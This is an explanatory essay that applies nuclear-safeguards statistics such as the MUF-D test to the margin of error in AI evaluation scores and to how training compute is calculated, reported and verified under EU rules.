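The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. At each plant, the operator regularly adds the opening stock to the material that came in, then subtracts the material that went out and the closing stock. With perfect measurements and no losses, the answer would be zero.

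*Nuclear material accountancy and data verification (the muf-d-problem)* describes a procedure in which inspectors check the operator's data against their own measurements and, if they find no significant difference, calculate the balance entirely from the operator's figures. An operator who had removed plutonium could therefore make the books balance by overstating what was left, as long as the inspectors didn't detect the overstatement.

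Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty*, describe two tests for this. In the first, inspectors look at each remeasured item separately and raise an alarm if the declared value exceeds their own by more than about three standard deviations of the normal difference. In the second, they combine the differences to look for a small overstatement spread over many items. They calculate the D (for "difference") statistic:

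D = N × Σ(Oⱼ − Iⱼ) / n

Here N is the number of items in the group, n is the number the inspectors remeasured, Oⱼ is the operator's declared value for item j, and Iⱼ is the inspectors' value. D estimates how many kilograms the operator has overstated in total.

Even with an honest operator, D will rarely be exactly zero. If the errors don't depend on the size of the item, its standard deviation is

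σ_D = N × √(σ_R²/n + σ_S²)

where σ_R is the noise in one comparison, from the operator's and the inspectors' instruments together, and σ_S is the typical size of the bias between them. Nobody knows the bias in a particular inspection, but records of earlier inspections show how far it tends to stray from zero.

Take a store of 100 cans of plutonium, of which the inspectors remeasure 10. The combined noise is 0.02 kg per can and the bias is typically 0.01 kg per can. Then

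σ_D = 100 × √(0.02²/10 + 0.01²) ≈ 1.18 kg

If the inspectors set the alarm at three standard deviations, they will investigate any D above 3.55 kg. An honest operator would set off the alarm about once in 740 inspections. If the operator has taken 5 kg, at 50 grams a can, the inspectors will catch the shortfall about 89% of the time. If the operator has taken only 2 kg, they will catch the shortfall less than 10% of the time.

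An operator could exploit this by taking 2 kg in each of four inspection periods, for a total of 8 kg, the amount of plutonium that the IAEA counts as a "significant quantity". If the errors in the four periods are independent, the operator has a two-in-three chance of never setting off the alarm. Inspectors can raise their chance of catching the theft from about 33% to 65% by adding up the four values of D and testing the total.

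The 89% figure also assumes that the operator took the same amount from every can. If it took 1 kg from each of five cans instead, a random sample of ten would miss all five about 58% of the time, and neither test can find a difference in a can that nobody remeasured. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* (1987) warns that detection probabilities for a test combining D with the plant's material balance can be "far too optimistic" if inspectors calculate them with the standard deviation for an honest operator.

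### Why more samples stop helping

Averaging reduces noise but not bias, so only the first term under the square root in σ_D shrinks as the inspectors remeasure more cans. The table shows the effect for the store of 100 cans.

| Cans remeasured | Typical bias per can | Standard deviation of D | Alarm level | Chance of catching a 5 kg shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 kg | 2.24 kg | 6.71 kg | 22% |
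| 10 | 0.01 kg | 1.18 kg | 3.55 kg | 89% |
| 40 | 0.01 kg | 1.05 kg | 3.15 kg | 96% |
| 100 | 0.01 kg | 1.02 kg | 3.06 kg | 97% |
| 10 | 0.005 kg | 0.81 kg | 2.42 kg | 99.9% |

Measuring all 100 cans instead of 10 takes ten times the work but lowers the standard deviation by only 14%. The inspectors would do better to keep the sample at 10 and halve the bias, for example by calibrating both sets of instruments against a better reference.

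Inspectors can also start from the loss they need to detect and calculate how much measurement noise they can tolerate. Burr and colleagues give the example of an 8 kg loss that inspectors want to catch 95% of the time, while accepting false alarms 5% of the time. The standard deviation then has to be no more than 8/3.3, or about 2.4 kg. The 3.3 is the sum of 1.65 standard deviations to keep false alarms down to 5% and another 1.65 to keep missed losses down to 5%. If the measurements are noisier than that, inspectors know before they start that the inspection can't meet both targets.

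All of this depends on knowing σ_R and σ_S, which the inspectors have to estimate from earlier pairs of measurements. If two instruments have each measured the same cans once, the variation that the two sets of readings share reflects real differences between the cans, and the rest is error. Burr and colleagues simulated how many pairs this takes. Two inspection periods with two pairs each gave estimates too uncertain to be useful. Three to five periods with ten pairs each, which they consider realistic, gave better estimates.

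Overestimating the noise raises the alarm level, so an operator has more room to cheat if its instruments appear noisier than they are. It could get the same advantage without misrepresenting the noise, by never replacing old equipment.

### Target values for measurement uncertainty

The IAEA limits this advantage by publishing the uncertainties that a typical plant laboratory or inspector should achieve under normal conditions, in *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). For an electronic balance, the target is 0.02% for noise and 0.02% for bias, which combine to 0.03%. For the volume of a dilute solution in a process tank, it is 1% for each, or 1.4% in total. If readings from a plant's scales scatter by 0.5%, an inspector can see at once that something is wrong with the scales or the records.

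The values come mainly from paired measurements, in which an operator and an inspector measured the same material. The IAEA has kept more than 30 years of these pairs. Its analysts use them to estimate the noise and bias, and experts from plants, laboratories and national authorities review the results. Because the estimates come from real disagreements between instruments, they include errors whose causes nobody has identified, which an estimate built from a list of known causes would leave out.

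The IAEA describes the targets as goals and a reference, and they aren't legal limits. But the agency's standard agreement with states requires plants' measurement systems to meet the latest international standards or match them in quality, so a plant that falls far short would have to explain why.

At a meeting on the 2010 edition, some experts objected to listing noise and bias separately, since laboratories normally report one total uncertainty for each result. The evaluators replied that they needed both figures to calculate the uncertainty of a sum of many measurements. In the example of the 100 cans, a total uncertainty of 0.022 kg per can would fit many different mixtures of noise and bias, and D would be far more reliable if most of that uncertainty were noise. The meeting kept the two columns and added a third for the total.

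AI evaluators could collect similar values if developers and outside evaluators routinely scored the same model on the same tasks and kept both scores. For now, most of what evaluators know about the error in a score comes from statistical theory and repeated tests.

### The margin of error in an evaluation score

Suppose a model attempts n tasks and solves a proportion p of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks, in the way that a pollster treats voters. The standard error of the score is then

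√(p(1 − p) / n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For a score of 20% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, and the interval is 20% ± 3.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, and often they aren't. A reading test may include a dozen questions about one passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage gets many of them wrong. Miller measured this effect in the results of Anthropic models. On DROP, a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times what the simple formula gave. On a set of 250 mathematics questions, each translated into several languages, it was 1.9 times the simple formula's figure.

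Suppose the 500 tasks in the example come in 50 groups of ten. If success on one task in a group doesn't help predict success on the others, the margin stays at 3.5 points. If the model always solves either all ten or none, the test effectively has only 50 tasks, and the margin is 11 points. Real groups fall between these extremes. The calculation isn't new or difficult, and *evalci* (2026), which presents a software package for it, argues that evaluators have had the statistics but lacked a convenient tool.

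### Luck in the tasks and luck in the answers

A score can be too high because the evaluator happened to choose tasks that suit the model, or because the model happened to answer well on the day. Repeating the test reduces only the second kind of luck. If the model attempts each task K times, the variance of its score is

(V_tasks + V_answers / K) / n

V_tasks measures how much the model's chance of success differs between tasks, and V_answers measures how much its result on a single task varies from one attempt to the next. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks. Two attempts at each task cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds, so any further reduction requires new tasks.

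The choice of tasks counts as a source of error only if the evaluator wants to know how a model would perform on tasks beyond those in the test. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the institute's guidance on evaluation statistics in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the model's performance on the tasks in the test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider set of similar tasks. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they have to allow for the choice of tasks. NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A regulator who asks whether a model can hack into computers needs to know its generalized accuracy, since attackers won't limit themselves to the tasks in the test.

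The guidance also recommends a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. The method needs more assumptions than a simple average, but it gives narrower intervals and separates variation between repeated answers to the same question from variation between questions. In one NIST example, a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of table-reading questions and a set of logic questions. The models were more consistent when they repeated a single table question, but their performance varied more between table questions than between logic questions.

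The score of a coding agent (an AI model that writes and runs code by itself) can vary by several points when the same test is repeated. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six agents at two settings, ten times each, on the 500 tasks in the SWE-bench Verified test. The gap between an agent's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent averaged 23.9%, but a developer who ran it only once could have reported anything from 21.4% to 26.4%. Many published improvements are only 2 or 3 points, so they could be due to chance.

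Those models were fairly modest, but newer ones can vary too. *EvoWeb* (2026) tested recent Anthropic and OpenAI models three times each on building 32 web applications, with scores between 0 and 1. Claude Fable 5's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.004 between runs. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 varied by about 0.025, far more than the 0.001 gap between their scores.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had six combinations of agent and model each try 52 times to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Results from identical runs typically varied by more than the gap between the best and worst combinations. In comparisons of two combinations on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. Ranking the agents reliably would have required roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

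Variation between runs lets a developer report whichever run suits it, and it also affects what a score means. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time. A company buying a coding assistant may care most about the lowest figure, but a regulator worried about attacks should look at the highest, because an attacker who fails can usually try again.

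### Computation that doesn't repeat exactly

Miller advises evaluators against setting a model's "temperature" to zero to remove the luck in its answers. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next word or word fragment, so the evaluator is testing a changed model. In Bjarnason's results, one agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its normal temperature and 20.4% at zero. The lower setting introduced a bias of 11 points, and the results still varied from run to run.

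The results of the same calculation can vary because computers round numbers. BF16, a compact number format that AI developers commonly use, can store 1.0 and about 1.008, but nothing in between. If a computer adds 0.0016 to 1.0, the result rounds back to 1.0, and the same happens when it then adds 0.0027. If it adds the two small numbers together first, their sum of 0.0043 is just large enough for the total to round up to about 1.008. The result therefore depends on the order of addition, which can change with the number of chips and how they share the work.

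Such a tiny difference matters when two words are almost equally likely. It can change which word the model picks, and a long chain of reasoning that continues from a different word can reach a different conclusion. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests that a computer handles together). On a small set of competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the combinations of about 9 points in BF16 and zero in FP32, a more precise number format. On a larger set of problems, the standard deviation was 1 point in BF16 and 0.1 in FP32.

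Outside evaluators have little control over any of this when they test a model over the internet. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services give varying answers even at temperature zero. It attributes this mainly to the changing load on the servers, which alters the batch size. An evaluator's result can depend on how many other customers are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines has published code that prevents this, so developers could offer repeatable computation for official tests.

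A rerun may not reproduce a developer's transcript word for word, even if the developer was honest. An inspector who treated every mismatch as tampering would often accuse honest developers. The inspector has to know how much reruns differ when no one has tampered with the transcript, just as the IAEA has to know how much scales differ when no one has tampered with them.

### Memory, time limits and other machine resources

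Coding agents install software, run programs and test their work, so their scores also depend on the computer they work on. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) measured how much. Anthropic's staff had noticed that their scores on a test called Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the computing system, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

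The test recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system had treated this amount as a strict limit and shut down any task that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system was more lenient. Anthropic then ran the test at six resource levels, from the strict limit to no limit, with the same model, harness and tasks.

The model's score was 6 points higher with no resource limit than with the strict one. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra room mainly prevented crashes. System errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely changed because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the model must have been solving tasks that it couldn't solve before. On one statistics task, some models began by installing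 a large set of standard tools, which worked when memory was generous. When it was tight, the task crashed before the model had written any of its solution.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, which needs less memory. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also saw scores change with the time of day, probably because of internet traffic, but didn't measure this properly. It recommends that readers be sceptical of any leaderboard lead of less than 3 points until they know the machines were comparable.

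Much of what Anthropic calls infrastructure noise is bias, because a tight memory limit lowers the score in every run, and more tasks or runs won't remove it. Suppose an outsider doesn't know which setup a developer used, and estimates that this adds an uncertainty of 2 points (one standard deviation) to the score of 20% on 500 tasks. The combined standard error is √(1.8² + 2²), or 2.7 points, so the 95% margin grows from 3.5 points to 5.3. With 2,000 tasks, it would still be 4.3 points.

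The remedy is to keep the resources constant and publish what they are. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since reset its limits using Anthropic's method, and now gives agents eight hours for every task. It reports that leading models rarely run out of time. Matching the setup is harder for outsiders than for developers, because a developer can reserve machines for its tests, while an outside evaluator who uses the public service shares them with everyone else. An outside check may therefore be noisier than the measurement it is meant to test.

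### When a score falls just below the line

Suppose a company has promised to add safeguards if its model can solve at least 22% of a class of hacking tasks. It tests the model on 500 of them, and the model solves 100, or 20%. The company announces that the model is below the threshold. But the margin of error is 3.5 points, so the true rate could be 22% or more. The same problem arises with a threshold for any measured quantity, including training compute.

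Someone has to bear this uncertainty. If the company has to show that the model is below the line, a doubtful result means adding the safeguards. If the regulator has to show that it is above, a doubtful result means that the company can carry on. A rule can settle the matter with a one-sided confidence bound. Since only one direction matters, a 95% bound uses 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96:

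upper bound = 20% + 1.645 × 1.8 = 22.9%

lower bound = 20% − 1.645 × 1.8 = 17.1%

This model fails if the company must show that the upper bound is below 22%, but passes easily if the regulator must show that the lower bound is above 22%. The table compares these two rules with one that uses only the score. It gives each rule's approximate chance of clearing a model whose true success rate is 3 points below the threshold and one whose true rate is 3 points above it.

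| Rule for clearing the model | Most tasks it can solve, out of 500 | Chance of clearing a model at 19% | Chance of clearing a model at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound below 22% | 95 | 52% | 0.1% |
| Score below 22% | 109 | 95% | 5% |
| Lower bound not above 22% | 125 | Over 99% | 52% |

The first rule almost never passes the more dangerous model, but it also fails the safer one about half the time. Developers would object to that, with good reason if the safeguards delay a useful product. The third rule passes nearly every harmless model, but it also passes the dangerous one about half the time. Nuclear inspectors use something close to the third rule. They raise an alarm only when the evidence against the operator is strong, because accusing a state is serious and they can inspect again next month. But a regulator may not get a second chance once a company has released a model.

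The choice of rule also affects whether developers have a reason to measure well. A developer gains from a small, noisy test if the regulator has to prove that the model is over the line. With 100 tasks instead of 500, even a score of 29% would leave the lower bound under 22%. If the developer has to prove that the model is under the line, a small test makes that harder. The model would have to score 15% or less on 100 tasks, compared with 19% on 500 and 20.5% on 2,000. For dangerous abilities, the upper bound is the better rule because the developer controls the test and can pay for a larger one.

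When a model solves none of the tasks in a small test, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. But a model that succeeds 5.8% of the time would fail 50 independent tasks in a row about once in 20 tries, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate after 50 failures is 5.8%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks. Showing that the success rate is below 1% would therefore take about 300 tasks with no successes.

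A rule also has to specify how to calculate the bound, or a developer can choose the calculation that gives the lowest one. If the 500 hacking tasks come in related groups that double the standard error, the upper bound for a score of 20% is 25.9%, not 22.9%. If the developer reports benchmark accuracy, the bound doesn't include any uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The company or regulator would need to specify in advance how to treat related tasks, how many attempts the model gets at each task, and what resources it can use. In early 2026 NIST invited comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of recommended practices that would be voluntary.

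The size of the test should depend on the decision, as it does for nuclear inspectors. Eurachem's *Setting and Using Target Uncertainty in Chemical Measurement*, a guide for laboratories whose regulator hasn't set a limit, discusses basing the required precision on the smallest difference the laboratory must reliably detect. Dividing that difference by 3.3, as in the plutonium example, gives the largest acceptable standard error for a 5% error rate in each direction. Telling a model at 19% from one at 25% requires a standard error of at most 1.8 points, which takes about 500 independent tasks. Telling 21% from 23% requires at most 0.6 points, which takes more than 4,000 tasks.

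## How training compute is measured and checked

Training compute has a legal threshold. Unlike an evaluation score, it has an exact value, because a training run performs a definite number of operations. Developers usually calculate this number from the model's design or from the hardware used to train it, rather than counting each operation.

### Calculating from the model's design

A language model processes its training text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it uses every one of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

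C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens,

C ≈ 6 × 2×10¹¹ × 2×10¹³ = 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP

The formula leaves out some extra work the model does on long passages, where it compares each token with earlier ones, but the omission usually makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP and the detailed calculation 4.06×10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

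Mistakes can be much larger for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. N should include only these active parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 6×10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider who knew the total number of parameters but not the number active would calculate 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP, which is 20 times too high. Developers know the right values of N and D, but many don't publish them.

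### Calculating from the hardware

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran, and their utilisation, which is the share of the peak speed that they achieved in practice. Suppose 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to that of an Nvidia H100, run for 70 days (6.05 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

C = 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 6.05×10⁶ ≈ 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP

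Chips never run at peak speed for long, because they have to wait for data and for other calculations to finish. According to Erben and colleagues, utilisation in language model training is typically between 20% and 60%. The table shows how much this changes the total compute for the same chips over the same 70 days.

| Utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP |
| 30% | 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP |
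| 40% | 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP |
| 45% | 2.7×10²⁵ FLOP |
| 60% | 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP |

An outsider could check the number of chips against invoices and their peak speed against the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is harder to check because the figure comes from the developer's own software.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format and is typically about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the chips in the example had used 8-bit numbers throughout and reached 40% of that higher peak, the total would be 4.8×10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who put the 16-bit speed into the formula would report half of that.

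The two methods agree in this example because the numbers are convenient. Across 23 real estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A developer who claimed 30% utilisation instead of 40% would lower the hardware figure by 25%, but the geometric mean by only 13%.

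Asking for both figures can also expose omissions, because the hardware figure normally includes everything the chips did, while the design figure includes only the training that the developer describes. But the regulator can act only when the two figures differ by more than they usually do. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance, but a dishonest developer could omit a lot of training without reaching that threshold.

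### The European accuracy rule

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that developers should estimate the total before they start the main training run. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep monitoring the model's compute in case it rises. A notification should give the total to two significant figures and describe how the developer calculated it.

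Developers can use any method, as long as the estimate is, in their own "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainties. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

If a developer reports 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP, the true total could be 30% higher, or 3.1×10²⁵. The difference is about 7×10²⁴ FLOP, which is equivalent to another 21 days of training on the same 10,000 chips and nearly three-quarters of the amount that triggers the EU's rules.

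This margin matters little to a developer well above the threshold, which has to notify the Commission anyway, but near the threshold it can determine whether the rules apply. A run that took 1.28×10²⁵ FLOP is within 30% of an estimate of 9.9×10²⁴, which would require no notification. A small change in an assumption can have the same effect. If the 10,000 chips run for 28 days, the total is 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation and 1.02×10²⁵ at 42%.

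A developer that deliberately picked the lower figure would not be using its best judgement, but the Commission could prove this only by showing what the developer believed when it made the estimate.

The Commission allows the margin because developers may have to estimate the total before training is complete. A 30% margin is also stricter than it looks, because the two standard methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues add that even a twofold difference matters little when regulators set thresholds a factor of ten apart. That is a fair reason to tolerate noise in the estimates, but a weaker reason to resolve every doubt in the developer's favour. The Commission could keep the 30% margin but apply it in the cautious direction, and count any estimate above 7.7×10²⁴ FLOP as over the threshold. The bias correction for power-plant monitors is one-sided in the same way.

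### What goes into the total

A developer can also change the total by choosing what to include, even if every reading is accurate. The guidelines' general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The main training run | Yes |
| Later training by the same developer | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Yes |
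| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training models that the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Training the "teacher" model in distillation | No |
| Training separate reward models, which score a model's answers | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks) | No |

Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the final run, because abandoned experiments teach the staff something but don't change the finished model. The rule is harder to apply when a run fails partway and continues from an earlier point. Suppose the training in the example fails on day 50 and the developer restarts from a copy of the model saved on day 40. The chips will run for 80 days to produce 70 days of useful training. The developer can reasonably leave out the ten lost days, but an outsider who measures compute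 from the hardware will get 2.8×10²⁵ FLOP instead of 2.4×10²⁵, and will need evidence that the ten days were lost.

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for itself or another model to train on. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 200 billion parameters uses about 8×10²⁴ FLOP to write 20 trillion tokens. If the developer keeps the best 2 trillion, training a model of the same size on them takes only 2.4×10²⁴ FLOP. The guidelines count the compute used to write all 20 trillion tokens, including the rejected ones. But the Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text, so the developer could remove the 8×10²⁴ FLOP from its total by publishing the data. Developers may not use this loophole much, since few would want to give competitors such expensive data.

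Erben and colleagues recommend excluding the compute used to generate ordinary synthetic data. They argue that developers can reuse the data for many models and that auditors can't reliably recognise it in a dataset. Their advice is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, whose preamble includes synthetic data generation in training compute.

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher. Suppose the student has 20 billion parameters, the teacher is the 200-billion-parameter model from the example, and the student learns from the teacher's outputs on 20 trillion tokens. There are three possible totals:

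| What the developer counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Only the student's own training | 2.4×10²⁴ FLOP |
| The student's training and the teacher's outputs | 1.04×10²⁵ FLOP |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 3.4×10²⁵ FLOP |

The guidelines rule out the last total. Their general rule points to the middle total, which is just over the threshold, but the list of exceptions mentions the teacher's training without separately addressing its outputs. A developer that read the exception as covering all of distillation would report less than a quarter of the middle total.

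Reinforcement learning causes a similar problem. The model attempts many tasks, and training then strengthens whatever worked. The attempts can take far more compute than the training that follows. For AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, Erben and colleagues calculate that choosing each move took about 5.4×10¹³ FLOP, while training on it took about 10¹¹. Counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute. Developers of language models have used a much smaller share of their compute on this stage, but that share has grown. Meta used roughly 1% of Llama 3's compute for supervised fine-tuning, according to an estimate in the same study, whereas DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run.

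Fine-tuning by another company follows a separate rule. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that a company normally takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model in the example, that limit is 8×10²⁴ FLOP, so another company could add 7×10²⁴ FLOP without taking on those duties, while the original developer would have to count the same work. If the company can't find out or estimate the original total, and the model is one with systemic risk, the limit is a third of the EU threshold, or 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP.

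Two reasonable rules for counting compute can give totals that differ tenfold when a developer merges models. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP, the guidelines give a total of 10²⁶. If the result is a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest single figure, 10²⁵, because they think the combination mostly uses abilities that the separate models already had. They concede that a developer could hide compute under their rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

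### Checking the documents

For now, regulators can do little more than compare documents. The European Commission could begin enforcing the EU's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit evaluating these models has 36 staff. The Commission can ask a developer for its training time, compute and energy use, and check whether the figures are consistent. This takes little effort, but it can't detect false figures that agree with each other.

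A July 2026 amendment to the AI Act gave the EU's AI Office the power to compel information and carry out inspections. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes these powers in connection with certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, so the powers may not extend to the data centre where a developer trains the model.

Cloud companies could provide a more independent record, because many developers rent chips from them and they already track usage for billing. Erben and colleagues consider this technically feasible but legally difficult, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. A developer could also split its work between several cloud companies, leaving each with only part of the record. The record isn't independent if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group or work closely together.

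### Counting chips and their hours

An inspector who knows how many chips a developer has can calculate the most compute it could have used. In the example, 10,000 chips running for 70 days could perform 6×10²⁵ FLOP at their theoretical peak, or 3.6×10²⁵ at 60% utilisation. The developer can't reduce either figure by claiming low utilisation.

The chip inventory has to be complete, but the developer still controls which sites it declares and how it uses the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips, and install cameras to check that none leave. Inspectors would look for undeclared chips by following the supply chain from the factories. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture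 to destruction.

Counting needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that inspections could begin immediately. Inspections would mainly require staff and access to private buildings. Governments have tried a weaker version that relies on companies' reports. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The cluster in the example has a tenth of that capacity, so its owner would not have had to report it, even though it can cross the EU's threshold in about a month.

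### Power and network traffic

Chips use more electricity when they are working. Suppose each chip in the example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The cluster then draws 14 megawatts and uses about 23.5 gigawatt-hours in 70 days. Another 21 days of training, the amount that the EU's 30% margin could hide, would add about 7 gigawatt-hours. If the developer claimed that the chips were switched off, an outsider with the site's electricity records could easily notice the extra use.

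It is much harder to tell from power use what busy chips are doing. The developer could say the chips were answering customers' questions during the extra 21 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes sensors near the chips that could show whether the chips draw more power than the declared work needs, or whether that work runs suspiciously slowly. The developer would still control the software and could try to make one kind of work resemble another. Scher and Thiergart doubted that power use alone could identify the work of an uncooperative state, though they thought temporary access to the code would help. Electricity meters are cheap and already in place, but this kind of analysis is still being researched.

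Network traffic gives better evidence of training. Thousands of chips training one model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips used to answer questions can work in small groups that send out only text. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes monitoring devices, vetted by both sides, that would record a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or individual chips. The main drawback is that this data could reveal the developer's model and methods. The developer would also have to let outsiders attach equipment to its most valuable machines, and it would still control any connections the devices didn't cover.

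Another option is to make large-scale training impractical on some of the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry a model's answers but not the data that chips exchange during training. An inspector could then leave those groups out of the count without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart thought this would need only minor changes to existing technology. But the developer couldn't use these chips for large training runs later, even lawful ones, without changing the network again.

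### Rerunning parts of the training

During a long training run, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. An inspector can pick two consecutive checkpoints, repeat the training between them with the declared data and code, and check whether the result matches the second checkpoint. The idea comes from "proof-of-learning", a 2021 proposal by Jia and colleagues, and Shavit made it part of a wider monitoring scheme in 2023.

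Suppose the developer in the example saved 1,000 checkpoints. Each segment of training between checkpoints took 2.4×10²² FLOP, so rerunning ten segments takes 1% of the original compute. Erben and colleagues give a rough price of $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the cost of the rerun at about $170,000. If 5% of the segments were false, a random sample of ten would include at least one false segment about 40% of the time, and a sample of 59 would do so about 95% of the time. The developer has to hand over a fixed record of the checkpoints before the inspector chooses which segments to rerun, because otherwise it could prepare only the chosen segments.

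Because of rounding, even an honest rerun will match only approximately, and a cheat could try to stay within the normal range of differences.

Reruns are good evidence that the declared training produced the declared model. If the developer left out a week of training in the middle, rerunning the declared steps from the checkpoint before the gap wouldn't produce the checkpoint after it. But reruns can't detect compute used outside the declared sequence. A developer could use 8×10²⁴ FLOP to generate synthetic data, describe the result as purchased text, and pass every rerun. It could also start from a partly trained model without being caught, unless the inspector checks that the first checkpoint is untrained.

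Providing a place to do the reruns is the greater expense. The inspector needs the developer's data, code and model, all of which competitors would like to steal. Scher and Thiergart call for a data centre that both sides trust, which they describe as "a tall order". They list it among the projects that governments would have to start early because development would take years. A national regulator checking a domestic company has an easier task than two rival states, and could perhaps do the reruns inside the developer's own building, although the developer would then control the machines used to test its claims.

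### Receipts from the chips

None of these checks alone shows what every chip did all the time. Compute receipts would show this, because each chip would produce a signed record of how much work it did and for which job.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that could produce such records. A second processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could monitor everything that went in or out. Both would be inside a tamper-proof case, and any attempt to open it would erase the secret key the chip uses for signing. The records from thousands of chips could then support a single statement, such as that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or any other details of the training.

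The receipts are most useful when the inspector compares them with the chip inventory. In the example, 10,000 chips have 16.8 million chip-hours available over 70 days. Suppose receipts account for 16 million hours, including idle time. At 60% utilisation, the chips could have performed at most 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP in the missing 800,000 hours. That is less than a quarter of the compute that could go unreported within the EU's 30% margin, and the inspector doesn't need to trust the developer's estimate. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre's operator could use the same reasoning to show that there are too few unexplained hours for a violation.

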